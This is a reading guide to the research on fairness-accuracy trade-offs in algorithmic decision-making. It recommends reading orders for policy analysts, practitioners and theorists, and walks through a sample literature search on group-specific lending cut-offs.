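A policy analyst could begin with Raghavan's overview and then read Lighthouse Reports on Amsterdam, which shows the same conflicts in a working system. The textbook's law chapter could come next, followed by the CFPB's 2026 rule for more recent changes in the law. Relman Colfax's reports on Upstart then show what a search for a fairer model involves, and Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas explain why such a model cannot be defined by numbers alone. The references in Bosri and colleagues lead to most of the research on public opinion.

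For a practitioner, Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health care should come first, because the choice of which outcome to predict can matter more than any later adjustment. The textbook's chapter on classification comes next, followed by Cruz and Hardt, who show how much simple post-processing can achieve, and Rodolfa and colleagues, who test it on public programs. The reductions method is worth learning if the law or missing data prevents the use of group membership at decision time. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys tools that help people choose a point on a frontier once they have one.

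A theorist should start with the short proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) then explains the conflict between those two criteria visually. The theory of optimal rules comes next, in the order Hardt and colleagues, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, Menon and Williamson, and Wilms and Heitz.

A separate line of work in economics starts with Liang and colleagues, who assume that the designer knows the true distributions. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes later work, including Liu and Molinari's 2024 methods for estimating the frontier from data and a test by Auerbach and colleagues for whether an algorithm could be made both fairer and more accurate. Champion's *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (2025) is useful for the philosophical question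 of how to justify optimizing for several goals.

### A worked search

Suppose a lender asks whether it needs different cut-offs for different groups to get the best trade-off between profit and fairness.

1. **Find the primary paper.** A search for "optimal", "fairness constraint" and "threshold" leads to Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) and their theorem on group-specific cut-offs.
2. **Look for corrections.** Google Scholar lists the papers that cite a given paper and can search within them. Adding "Pareto frontier" finds Wilms and Heitz (2026). They point out that the 2017 theorem and two similar ones cover only standard metrics and only full equality, and show that with other measures the best rule may approve people *below* a cut-off. The original theorem still holds for its own criteria.
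3. **Try a second vocabulary.** Wilms and Heitz's criticism concerns three particular papers, so it does not mean that nobody had studied partial equality before. Searching for "Bayes-optimal" and "fair" finds Menon and Williamson, who had done so in 2017.
4. **Sort by date.** The newest result is *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), from November. It proves that varying a single number traces the whole frontier through group-specific cut-offs, and limits the range a program must search. A reader should check whether the proof allows tied scores, which the 2017 theorem did not.
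5. **Look for critics.** Searching for "fairness-accuracy tradeoffs" and "real-world" finds *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments. It objects that much of the literature uses data and metrics far removed from real decisions, and tests fixes that change only one step in building a model. In its own setting, trade-offs were "the exception rather than the rule", although it accepts that the theorems are valid.

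The critics and the theorists answer different questions. A lender whose model already makes the best use of its data will generally need group-specific cut-offs, where the law permits them, to narrow a gap in one of the common fairness metrics at the lowest cost. If the model is poor, the lender may first be able to improve it in ways that increase both profit and fairness. Many tax assessors apparently could make their assessments both more accurate and fairer in the same way.
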